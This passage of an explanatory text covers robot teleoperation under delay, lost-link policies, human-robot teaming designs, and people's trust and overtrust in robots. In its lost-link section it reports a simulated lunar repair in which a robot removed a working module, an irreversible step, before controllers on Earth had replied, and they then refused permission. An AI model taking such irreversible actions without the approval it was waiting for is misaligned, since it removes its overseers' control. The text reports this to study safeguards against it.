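A link can also be weak, carrying little data, even when its delay is short. Fong and colleagues put the capacity of space links at between a few hundred and a few million bits per second. A one-megabyte photograph would take four seconds to send at two million bits per second, but more than four hours at 500. An operator on the weaker link has to choose which pictures are worth sending.

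### Ways to wait less

A predictive display shows the operator where the robot should be by now. In the design Sheridan (1984) describes in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, the computer sends every command to both the robot and a model of it, then draws the model over the delayed video. If the operator stops moving, the video catches up and the two images coincide. Sheridan reports that with delays of one to three seconds, the display cut completion times by 50 to 150%. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so he probably means that tasks took 50 to 150% longer without the display.

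The display only partly offsets the effects of delay. In one driving simulation that Musicant and colleagues review, a half-second delay reduced speed by 30% and increased deviation from the path by 148%. Adding a predictive display brought speed back to about 90% of normal, but drivers still strayed about 60% further from the path than they had without delay. In the students' test at 150 milliseconds, the display made no measurable difference, since the delay had done little harm. A predictive display is also limited by its model, so it won't show that a wheel is slipping in soft sand until the video does.

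A better remedy for long delays is to wait less often, by sending short commands that the robot completes itself. If each command covered five moves, the 20-move job would need four waits. With a 20-minute round trip, the job would take 1.4 hours instead of 6.7.

In *Lunar Rover Cargo Transport*, Krawciw, Olmedo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a Canadian rover weighing about a tonne. They added five seconds of delay in each direction, limited the link to two megabits per second, and worked at night under a spotlight that imitated the low Sun at the Moon's south pole. On the first drive, operators sent the rover along short stretches of path while it built a map with laser scanners. It could then repeat the whole route in either direction without further steering. It also backed under its cargo, which required stopping within 7.5 centimetres of its target lengthwise and 10 centimetres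 sideways.

Most of the waiting therefore happens once, on the first drive. This works well for a supply route but poorly for exploration, where the rover may never repeat a route. It also relies on the route staying the same, which is more likely on the Moon than on a road in Ukraine.

The last remedy is to let the robot plan on board. Luebbers, Chang and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration*, using the example of a hypothetical robot on Jupiter's moon Europa. Signals would take hours to reach Earth and return, radiation would destroy the robot within weeks, and it would run on batteries, so every exchange with Earth would use time and power it could not replace. The robot would have to choose its own targets and recover from its own faults. Mars rovers have operated with far less autonomy than this.

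### Planning a drive for Perseverance

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, shares route planning with people on Earth. The planners normally study terrain images and data, then mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover receives the plan through NASA's Deep Space Network and drives the route on its own. Between waypoints, its AutoNav software steers around obstacles, but it can use only the view from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead.

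In December 2025, engineers gave the waypoint planning to Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and to produce a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

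To check the plan, engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that the model had not been given showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely. NASA's announcement therefore goes slightly too far in describing the route as planned without the input of human route planners.

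Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the engineers expect this method to halve planning time, but two successful drives cannot confirm that estimate. The communication delay stayed the same because the model planned the drives on Earth. The method could reduce the human work between one day's results and the next day's commands.

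That work can be hard on people. A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Marquez writes that for the first 90 days of the Curiosity mission, operators and scientists therefore shifted their work and sleep 40 minutes later every day.

### Cables and relays underground

Unlike Mars teams, rescuers often don't know when they will next receive data from their robot, because rock and concrete absorb radio signals and a robot may lose contact simply by turning a corner.

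One solution is to drop small radio relays along the way. In the CSIRO team's search system, the operator could request a relay at a particular place, and the robots determined which was best placed to deliver it. Each relay extended the network further underground. Robinson and colleagues report that the robots also shared their maps, so if one left a side passage unexplored, another could take over. A broken link therefore did less harm, since the team didn't depend on any single robot for its knowledge of the site.

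A cable avoids the radio problem and can carry good video, but it limits the robot's range and can snag on stairs, pipes and debris. At Fukushima Daiichi, thick concrete walls blocked radio, so operators steered a tracked Japanese rescue robot called Quince through a cable that it unwound behind it. In October 2011, the cable failed while Quince was inside the Unit 2 reactor building. The operators could no longer drive it out and had to leave it there.

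Quince could climb stairs and cross rubble, but when its cable failed, it needed either a way to return without its operator or a second link through which the operator could bring it back. Variable autonomy would have helped only if the robot could have changed its own level of autonomy, because the only person who could change it could no longer reach the robot.

### Jamming in Ukraine

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal most easily when it is closer to the robot than the operator is. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer one kilometre away and an operator five kilometres away transmit with equal power, the noise reaches the robot 25 times as strong as the commands. Hills and buildings, which usually surround a ground robot, weaken the operator's signal further.

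Ukrainian forces steer most of their ground robots from a distance and need a way around jamming. One option, as at Fukushima, is a cable, here an optical fibre that carries commands and video. The robot unwinds the fibre as it moves, which avoids dragging the whole length over the ground. But the spool adds weight and limits range, and a passing vehicle or an explosion can cut the fibre. Fibre therefore suits one-way attacks better than daily supply runs along the same road.

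Onboard guidance removes the need for a constant link. On an attack drone, the operator typically selects a target in the video, and software tracks its shape and steers the last stretch even if jamming cuts the connection. But the software follows whatever the operator selected, including a heated decoy, and nobody can correct it once the link is lost. On a supply run, the robot follows a mapped road, as the Lava regiment's robot did. It moves more slowly and has more room for error, but the trip lasts much longer, so the robot is more likely to meet something that was not on the map.

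### When the link fails

Engineers have to decide in advance what a robot will do when messages stop coming. It can stop, go back the way it came, continue with its last instructions, or move to a place where it might regain contact. (A robot's emergency stop is a separate safeguard, meant to protect people nearby.)

A robot that stops and waits for instructions can prolong a failure, although stopping is the traditional choice in space and seems the most cautious. Huang, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated repair at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A power unit has shut down because a module inside it has failed, and the spare in storage is unusable. The only good modules are in a neighbouring unit that is switched on, and removing one would permanently damage its connector. The robot therefore needs approval from Earth, which is about to sink below the horizon.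 A robot following a standard procedure resets the unit three times, then stops and waits for new instructions while the power stays off.

Continuing before a reply arrives can be worse than waiting for one. In the same scenario, a robot acted on its planner's assumptions and removed a working module before controllers on Earth had replied, and they then refused permission.

One solution is to let the robot act on an unchecked assumption if it can undo the result, but require it to verify every condition before doing anything irreversible. For example, it can remove a failed module while it waits for approval, because removing it does no harm if the answer is no. The robot must also ask early enough to get a reply. If Earth will set in 20 minutes and a reply takes five, it must send its request within 15.

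Huang, Wei and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensor readings, in which a robot following this rule never took a hazardous action. A robot that acted on all its assumptions took one in 7% of trials. The checks added little time. The typical run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the robot verified everything before every action. The result is strong, but it depends on knowing beforehand which actions are irreversible.

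It can be hard to know whether an action can be reversed. A Mars rover can normally back up after driving forward, but Opportunity drove into a sand dune on the 446th Martian day of its mission, and engineers needed a month to get it out. Marquez suggests that operators may have relied too much on what the rover could do. Opportunity's twin, Spirit, broke through a crust into soft ground in 2009 and never got free.

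A robot has more reason to seek contact in a search than on Mars, because finding a survivor doesn't help them until the robot reports it. The CSIRO robots sometimes headed towards base until they had exchanged all their data, but this takes time away from the search. A robot 300 metres beyond the last relay, moving at half a metre per second, would need ten minutes to get back into range and another ten to return, which is two-thirds of a half-hour mission. The team reduced the time lost by letting one robot carry another's data. But a robot can only get back into range if the way is still open, and in an unstable building the rubble may have moved since it passed. Returning all the way to base carries the same risk and also ends the robot's part in the search.

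A robot that loses its link on a Ukrainian supply road is exposed to attack whatever it does next. If it stops in the open, it becomes an easy target for the small drones that one soldier blamed for most ground robot losses. Driving back takes it through the same danger and may lead a watching drone to its crew. Moving to higher ground may restore the signal but makes the robot easier to see. Continuing gets it off the road soonest, if it can drive without its operator. The Lava regiment's robot needed its operator for part of the route, so it might have gone no further if it had lost its link there.

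The right setting for a lost link also depends on what the robot is carrying, even when no weapon is involved. A crew might reasonably tell a robot carrying water to keep going, because they would risk only the machine and its cargo, but they would have to think much harder before giving the same instruction to a robot carrying a wounded soldier.

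## Giving people and robots a shared understanding of the task

An operator who loses contact with a robot has to predict what it will do next and, when contact returns, find out what it did. Both are much harder if the operator never understood the robot's plan. Dividing the work between operator and robot doesn't create that understanding, as the CSIRO operator found after a motor fault went unnoticed.

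### What teamwork requires

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) draw on how people work together to identify four requirements for a machine to join a team. Team members must agree to work together and signal if they can no longer do their part. They must be able to predict one another's actions well enough to plan their own. They must be able to redirect one another when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

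Common ground takes effort even among people with good equipment. In an Army exercise that the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called a staff member to check that they had seen it, because the display did not show who had noticed. Similarly, soldiers on a noisy radio say "roger that" to confirm they have received a message.

Automation can erode common ground by hiding problems from the people who work with it. When ice builds up on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot may compensate without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then take over late and unprepared. Klein and his co-authors expect an alarm with a fixed threshold to warn the crew too early or too late, because it doesn't account for the circumstances.

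Coordination also takes time. Fong (2018) reports in *Human-robot teaming* that in the 2013 tests with the K10 rover, the astronaut and the robot spent 15 of the survey's 50 minutes waiting, and 18 of the 46 minutes it took to deploy the telescope. Better coordination could have saved at most that much time, and some of the waiting probably had other causes.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns these ideas into three requirements engineers can build for. Observability means team members can see what matters about one another's status, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means their actions are regular enough for others to plan around. Directability means they can influence one another through orders, suggestions or warnings.

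All three apply in both directions, so a robot needs a way to detect that its operator has changed the plan. Designers should provide only as much of each as the job requires, because too much information can also cause problems.

### Coactive design and the jammed door

Coactive design starts from how the person and the robot depend on each other, rather than from a scale of autonomy. Some of these dependencies are unavoidable, as when a load is too heavy for the robot to lift alone. Others are opportunities to do better, as when one team member warns another to watch their step. Johnson and his co-authors suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle such opportunities.

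The designer begins by listing the subtasks and rating how well each possible performer could do each one. Green means the performer can do the subtask alone, yellow that it can but not reliably, orange that it can do only part of it, and red that it can't do it at all. The designer then rates each possible helper, using the same colours with different meanings. Green means the help would make the work more efficient, yellow that it would make the work more reliable, orange that it is essential, and red that no help is possible.

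Suppose the search robot in the burning building reaches a jammed door, and a casualty may be lying behind it. With the robot as performer and the operator as helper, the analysis might look like this:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Yellow: smoke sometimes hides it | Yellow: can mark it on the image | The operator needs the camera image and laser scan. The robot needs the marked position. |
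| Find out what is blocking the door | Orange: can measure resistance but not identify the cause | Orange: has to judge whether it is a lock, rubble or a person | The operator needs force readings, video and sound. The robot has to wait for a decision. |
| Push the door | Yellow: may push too hard | Yellow: can limit the force or stop the push | The operator needs a warning before the push and a live force reading. The robot needs a force limit and a stop command. |
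| Stay balanced | Green: corrects itself many times a second | Red: the link is too slow | Nothing. The robot has to manage alone. |
| Go through the gap | Green: can measure the gap and plan a path | Green: may see a quicker way | The operator needs to see the planned path and be able to change it. |

The table shows why the designer shouldn't automate the whole job. A robot that pushed until the door moved might be faster, but it could crush the casualty. Over a slow link, though, no operator can help the robot balance, so engineers have to make its balance reliable before it goes near a door. The designer would then repeat the analysis with the operator steering and the robot helping, for instance by warning that the gap is too narrow.

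Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams controlled a simulated humanoid through a link with at least half a second of delay. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. The team then made the script show each movement in advance and pause between steps. That wasn't enough, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

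In the five hose runs of the competition, the robot used 50 scripts, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the manual option of setting joints individually.

IHMC won with 52 points, ahead of the runner-up's 39. The win is weak evidence for coactive design, since the team had also put a lot of work into its walking software. The eight recoveries are stronger evidence, because a script running without a person could not have corrected those failures.

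### Operator mistakes at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015 used real robots. Each had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Operators sat in garages hundreds of metres from the course and relied on the robots' sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. DARPA restricted the link between operator and robot once the robot was indoors. IHMC came second, completing all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to its *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017).

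In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues found from the teams' own reports and from videos that all of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. They argue that hurrying caused problems for the operators, but that no robot moved fast enough to lose its balance through speed alone. They had expected the robots to be the main problem, but the contest convinced them it was the operators. The reports were voluntary, so they may leave out some failures, though several teams also admitted to software bugs.

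Even a simple job can take a lot of coordination. The fourth-placed team, NimbRo Rescue from the University of Bonn, used three operators to open one door (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018, *NimbRo Rescue*). One centred the robot in front of the door, another folded its delicate fingertips out of the way, and a third placed its hand under the handle. The robot then extended its legs, which pushed the handle up.

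On the first run, the hand missed the handle because the robot was too far away, and the job took 2 minutes and 25 seconds. The second run took 27 seconds. Practice may have helped, but the robot also had a shorter distance to travel because the team had restarted it in front of the door after an operator's mistake spoiled its exit from the vehicle.

Other errors came from outdated information. Observers led by Boston Engineering (2022) saw robots make the right movements to grasp a valve, but the valve was beside the hand. The operators had placed a model of the valve in a laser scan, and neither the model nor the scan had updated as the robot moved. In another run, a virtual valve stayed on the screen during later tasks. It distracted the operators only slightly because they knew the course thoroughly, but rescuers in an unfamiliar building might mistake such a leftover for a real object.

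Some teams worked around the slow link by drawing two robots on the screen. One showed where the robot was when the last image or scan arrived. The other, a "ghost", moved according to the robot's joint readings, which were small enough to send over the link. The operator could then estimate how far the robot had moved within the old picture. This works only while the robot's estimate of its own position is accurate and the surroundings don't move, so it would fail in shifting rubble.

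Atkeson's own team had a simpler safeguard. Its software estimated when the robot was about to push itself over and froze it. During the drilling task, the pause gave the operator time to return the robot to a safe posture.

Better displays would not have prevented every failure. Boston Engineering reports that robots that could easily topple failed 20% of their attempts at the door on average, compared with 2% for robots on a stable base. It found little correlation between how autonomous a robot was and how well it performed.

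### Displays of plans, reasons and uncertainty

The best-known scheme for deciding what a robot's display should include comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their situation awareness-based transparency model has three levels, which correspond to perception, comprehension and projection. At the jammed door, a display built on the model would include:

- Level 1, the robot's current state, goal and plan: it is pushing the door at half its maximum force.
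- Level 2, the reasons for the plan: the handle has turned but the door has not moved, so something is probably blocking it.
- Level 3, the expected result and its uncertainty: a harder push will probably open the door, but the robot has a one-in-five chance of falling.

Each level supports a different decision. With only the first level, the operator can see that the robot is pushing but cannot judge whether to let it push harder.

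In a 2016 experiment, Joseph Mercado, Chen and others tested whether the extra information was worth reading. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with software that recommended plans. Its recommendations were wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better decisions as the display added the software's reasons, and then its predictions and uncertainty, and their workload and response times did not increase.

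More explanation does not always help, though. Julia Wright, Chen and others had people manage a simulated convoy with a software adviser. Seeing the adviser's reasoning made participants less likely to accept bad advice, but further information that made the situation ambiguous undid the gain. The risk therefore seems to lie more in the kind of information than in the amount. (An explanation can also repair trust after a failure, which is a separate use.)

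The 2015 finals provide some evidence from real robots. Many teams previewed a movement on a simulated robot before sending the command. Boston Engineering reports that well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Teams chose whether to use previews, so the teams that built them may simply have been better prepared.

In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), Norton, Ober and colleagues also credit displays that combine several sensors in one scene and let the operator change the viewpoint. But 19 of the 20 teams that Boston Engineering studied combined sensor data in some way, so we can learn little from the finals about how teams would have done without it.

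Atkeson and his co-authors recommend that interfaces show as little as possible, and suggest that the ideal might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. This would suit an operator who only has to approve the robot's next step, but an operator trying to work out what is blocking a door needs force readings and a view from another angle. A sensible compromise would be to keep the main screen sparse and make the details easy to open.

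### Lights, sounds and movement

People working beside a robot often have no screen. Astrobee, the free-flying robot on the space station, is a cube 30 centimetres wide and can approach an astronaut from behind. Fong's team at NASA therefore studied how lights and sound could signal where the robot was heading, whether it was stuck or low on power, and whether its camera was streaming.

Researchers tried four ways for a flying robot to show its direction with lights, imitating a beacon, a pair of eyes, a car's indicators and the glow of a thruster. These signals carry little information, but people can read them at a glance without stopping work.

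A signal also has to match the urgency of its message. Fong's earlier slides, also titled *Human-robot teaming*, rank notifications in five steps, from information that a person can ignore to an alarm that continues until someone responds. If a robot used its strongest alarm to report routine progress, the crew would learn to ignore that alarm. The choice of signal also depends on distance, because sound can reach an astronaut who can't see the robot, while a touchscreen works only at arm's length.

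Spoken messages can carry more detail than lights, but they compete with people's voices. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in simulated medical emergencies. Twelve teams, with 115 health workers in total, tried to resuscitate a mannequin representing a one-year-old boy while actors playing relatives cried, shouted and interrupted. Some teams had a robotic supply cart that said which drawer held an item, some had one that blinked a light on the drawer, and some had an ordinary cart.

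Participants reported less effort with the talking cart than with the blinking cart or the ordinary one. The paper's abstract also reports a significant reduction in mental demand, but the test for mental demand narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.054), as did the test for overall workload (p = 0.086). Only 45 people returned workload surveys, 11 of them from the group with the blinking cart. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that speech is a good way for a robot to answer in a noisy room. Because a person secretly operated the cart from behind it, the experiment did not test whether a robot could understand the question there.

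### Shared maps and orders in ordinary language

A robot can follow an order such as "search the room past the stairs" only if its map identifies the room and the stairs. A semantic map adds labels such as "room" and "stairs" to the shapes the robot's sensors record. Software can then match the words of an order to places on the map, choose from the actions the robot can perform, and plan a route. If several robots and people share the map, a drone that detects a blocked stairway can warn the ground robot by updating the map.

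On 27 August 2026, the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated this combination in Maryland. According to ExecutiveGov, soldiers could direct teams of air and ground robots in ordinary language, and the system interpreted their intent and shared information through maps that updated in real time. Intent here means what the operator wants the robot to do, which is narrower than the commander's intent for a military operation. The laboratory hopes to reduce soldiers' workload and support operations where communication is difficult, but ExecutiveGov reports no measurements of either.

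Ordinary language is quick but easy to misunderstand. "Open the door on the left" is ambiguous if there are two doors on the left, or if the operator and the robot face different ways. The simplest safeguard is for the robot to highlight its chosen door on the shared map and wait for approval, much as a soldier repeats an order over the radio. But approving every choice takes time, so engineers prefer that the robot ask only when it is unsure.

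KnowNo, a 2023 method from researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, gives the robot a rule for when to ask a person for help. The researchers collect example orders with known correct answers and record how much confidence a language model gives each correct answer. They set a cut-off low enough that, for instance, 90% of the correct answers would pass it. During a mission, the robot keeps every possible answer above the cut-off. It acts if only one remains and asks for help if there are more.

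Suppose the cut-off is 0.25, and the model gives the near door a score of 0.50, the far door 0.40 and a cupboard 0.10. Both doors score above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the operator means. If the near door scored 0.85 and the far door 0.10, only the near door would be above the cut-off, and the robot would go ahead without asking. The method's guarantee holds only if the mission resembles the examples, and a mission in a collapsed building may not resemble them.

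A question is also useful only if the answer can arrive in time. Johnson and his co-authors describe a system that Fong built in 2001, in which a robot unsure about an obstacle sent the operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Letting the robot decide is reasonable when the obstacle is a rock in an open field, but dangerous when it is a door with a casualty behind it. On the Moon, where a reviewed answer can take five minutes, the robot should ask any questions before it sets off.

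### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Supporters of the word "teammate" want engineers to stop treating autonomy as an end in itself. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, calls for robots that function less like tools and more like teammates. For example, a robot may need its operator's help to identify an obstruction, and its force readings may help the operator do so. Such a robot is neither a tool, which does only what its user makes it do, nor a fully independent machine, which leaves its user out. Supporters use "teammate" to describe this mutual dependence and to remind designers to provide for it.

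The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word misleads people about what machines can do and who is responsible for them. He also rejects the assumption, built into Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that more automation must mean less human control. A camera, for example, can focus by itself while the photographer keeps full control over what to shoot and when. He argues that designers should aim for machines that do more and also give people more control.

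The concern about capability is well founded. A firefighter would expect a human teammate to mention a casualty they passed on the way to another job, but a robot may report only what its designers built it to detect. Fong, who himself describes humans and robots as teams, warns that people struggle to form accurate expectations of robots and that a humanlike appearance can deceive them. In 2004, Klein and his colleagues expected that machines might eventually join a team only as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and missing nuance. Language models have made that comparison look dated, but a robot that speaks fluently may mislead people even more about what it can do.

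Responsibility is a stronger reason to be cautious about calling a robot a teammate. Human teammates owe one another effort and can be held responsible for failing to make it. If the robot at the jammed door injures the casualty, investigators would need to know who set the force limit, who approved the push and what the display showed them. Calling the robot a teammate could divert attention from those people.

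The two sides disagree more about language than engineering. A designer who rejects the word "teammate" still has good reason to fill in the table for the jammed door. "Human-robot team" is a fair name for people and machines whose work depends on each other. "Teammate" is riskier, especially in training, where new operators need to learn exactly what the robot will not notice, report or do.

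## When people rely on a robot too much or too little

New operators rarely know exactly what a robot will miss, so they have to judge when to check its work. Some people rely on the robot too little and others too much. The Fukushima responders did not use their robots' autonomous functions, while volunteers in a staged fire in the United States followed a robot that had just led them in circles.

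### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A robot's trustworthiness is how likely it is to do a particular job properly in particular conditions. It does not depend on how much the user trusts or relies on the robot. A search robot that finds 95% of casualties in clear air is equally trustworthy whether the firefighter using it trusts it or doubts it.

The standard account of people's trust in machines is John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Their definition of trust requires that the outcome is uncertain and that the person has something to lose. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) summarises their account as saying that trust rests on what the machine does, how it works and why its designers built it. A firefighter might trust a robot because it found someone last week, because she knows its heat camera works through smoke,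 or because its makers designed it for fires.

Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches the machine, and they separate three aspects of the match:

- Calibration is the overall fit. Overtrust exceeds the robot's ability, and distrust falls short of it.
- Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in ability. If thick smoke cuts the robot's detection rate from 95% to 60% and the firefighter's trust barely moves, the resolution is poor.
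- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the robot, or the right moment. A firefighter who trusts the robot's driving but doubts its casualty detector has more specific trust than one with a single opinion of the whole machine.

### Why more trust is not the aim

A person should rely on the robot when doing so is likely to cost less than relying on their own judgement:

chance the robot is wrong × cost of its mistake < chance the person is wrong × cost of theirs

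Suppose one room in ten contains a casualty, and the robot misses 5% of casualties but never raises a false alarm. After it reports a room empty, the chance that someone is inside is 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or about 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 10 for a room nobody has searched. A firefighter with enough air for one more room should therefore skip the one the robot has searched. Once no unsearched rooms remain and the fire is under control, she should go back and check it, even though she trusts the robot as much as before, because missing a casualty is far worse than walking for a few extra minutes.

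In thick smoke, where the robot misses 40% of casualties, the chance that someone is in a room it reported empty rises to about 1 in 23. The unsearched room is still the better choice, but it is only a little over twice as likely to have someone in it, instead of 18 times as likely.

Kalluri cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and others in which a robot's performance correlated more strongly with people's trust in it (0.60) than any other factor did. But the robot's other attributes, including humanlike features, had a correlation of 0.45, so a friendly face may raise trust without making the robot any better at finding people.

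### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other information contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft. It can also lead them to miss a problem because no alarm sounded.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone-strike task. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial images, each for about two-thirds of a second and with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether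 to fire a missile.

On their own, participants were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The robot had told them it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, but people who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often.

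Self-doubt seems to have played a large part. Participants who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs, and they were no more confident after switching. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. If it had been right 90% of the time, deferring to it would have been sensible. The experiment therefore shows how readily people trust an unfamiliar machine, not whether they would ignore a failure they had seen.

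People may be warier when the question is a moral one. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, people who had received ethical advice from a robot commented on it in writing. Many questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the robot's advice blindly. However, people may not notice, or admit, how much advice has swayed them, and most of Holbrook's participants might have written similar comments.

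The opposite mistake is disuse, in which people stop using a capable robot after seeing it fail. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes an online simulation in which a robot guided people through an office to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through and around another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot offered to lead them to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another about as far away. Of the people it had led directly to the meeting room, 71% followed it to the exit, compared with 24% of those it had taken on the detour.

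These people were no worse off for ignoring the robot, since the marked exit was just as close. In a real fire, they might be hurt or killed if they ignored a robot that was directing them away from a marked route filled with smoke.

### Two models of how trust changes

Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang (2021), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, turn this sensitivity to failure into arithmetic. Their model represents trust with two running totals. Successes add to *a*, and failures add to *b*:

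trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The model takes its name from the beta distribution, a curve that statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a success rate. The starting totals represent what the person expected before meeting the robot. Suppose both start at 2, each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*:

| Events so far | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
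| Six successes | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Then one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Then 12 more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

After the failure, trust is 0.62, although the robot has succeeded six times in seven (86%). It takes 12 successes in a row to return trust to its level before the failure. Even over the long run, if the robot kept succeeding six times in seven, trust would settle at only about 0.67, because every six points added to *a* would come with three added to *b*. A person who weighs failures this heavily will always trust the robot less than its record warrants. That may still be reasonable if a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, but then the trust score measures how willing the person is to rely on the robot, rather than how often they expect it to succeed.

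Guo and Yang fitted the model separately to each of 39 people who had worked with simulated drones, and its predictions of their trust were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people's trust swung more widely than the model predicted, and others stayed sceptical throughout. The model also gives the robot a single trust score, so it cannot represent a firefighter who trusts the robot's driving but not its casualty detector.

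Kalluri's simulation is more elaborate but provides less evidence about people because it had no human participants. In each run, five software "humans" and five software "robots" worked on tasks for about 33 simulated hours. Rules raised a simulated human's trust after a success and lowered it after a failure, with failures weighing 1.5 times as much.

In one scenario, the robots were only 40% reliable and the team succeeded at a third of its tasks, yet trust finished at 73 out of 100, the highest of the five scenarios. Kalluri presents this as a warning about overtrust, but trust in that scenario was set to start at 70, compared with 20 to 50 in the others. It rose by only 3 points, the smallest increase of the five. The most productive scenario had the most reliable robots and finished with the lowest trust, 38, but trust had started at 20. The final ranking therefore reflects the settings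 more than how trust develops.

Kalluri also checked the program against the 2021 meta-analysis, and the program reproduced the strength of only four of eight influences on trust. The simulation still gives researchers a reason to test on people whether trust can keep rising while a robot fails at most of its work.

### The staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on relying on a robot too much. The researchers used a physical robot and artificial smoke. The volunteers, mostly students, came to read an article and answer questions. They also knew that the researchers were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room.

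Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a brightly coloured robot, secretly controlled by a researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While each volunteer was reading in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and its white arms were pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in, marked with exit signs, was in the other direction.

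All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. With some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher said it had broken down. With others, during the emergency, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in.

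Of the 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit (R&D World, 2016). Everyone in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the 16 people in the follow-up tests must have done so. Georgia Tech's announcement quotes Robinette as saying that all the volunteers followed the robot, but this applies only to the main experiment.

It is hard to know why the volunteers followed the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) lists the researchers' own doubts. The volunteers may have realised that they were in no danger. Students may trust technology more than other people do. Some may have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. This last explanation is plausible, since *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially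 assistive robots* mentions another experiment in which people obeyed a robot partly because they were keen to take part in research.

Experiments on robot-guided evacuation may not show how people would decide in a real emergency, because it is hard to convince volunteers that they are in danger. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, points out that volunteers know they are in an experiment, that word of a fake fire spreads quickly around a university, and that ethics boards won't allow researchers to put anyone at real risk.

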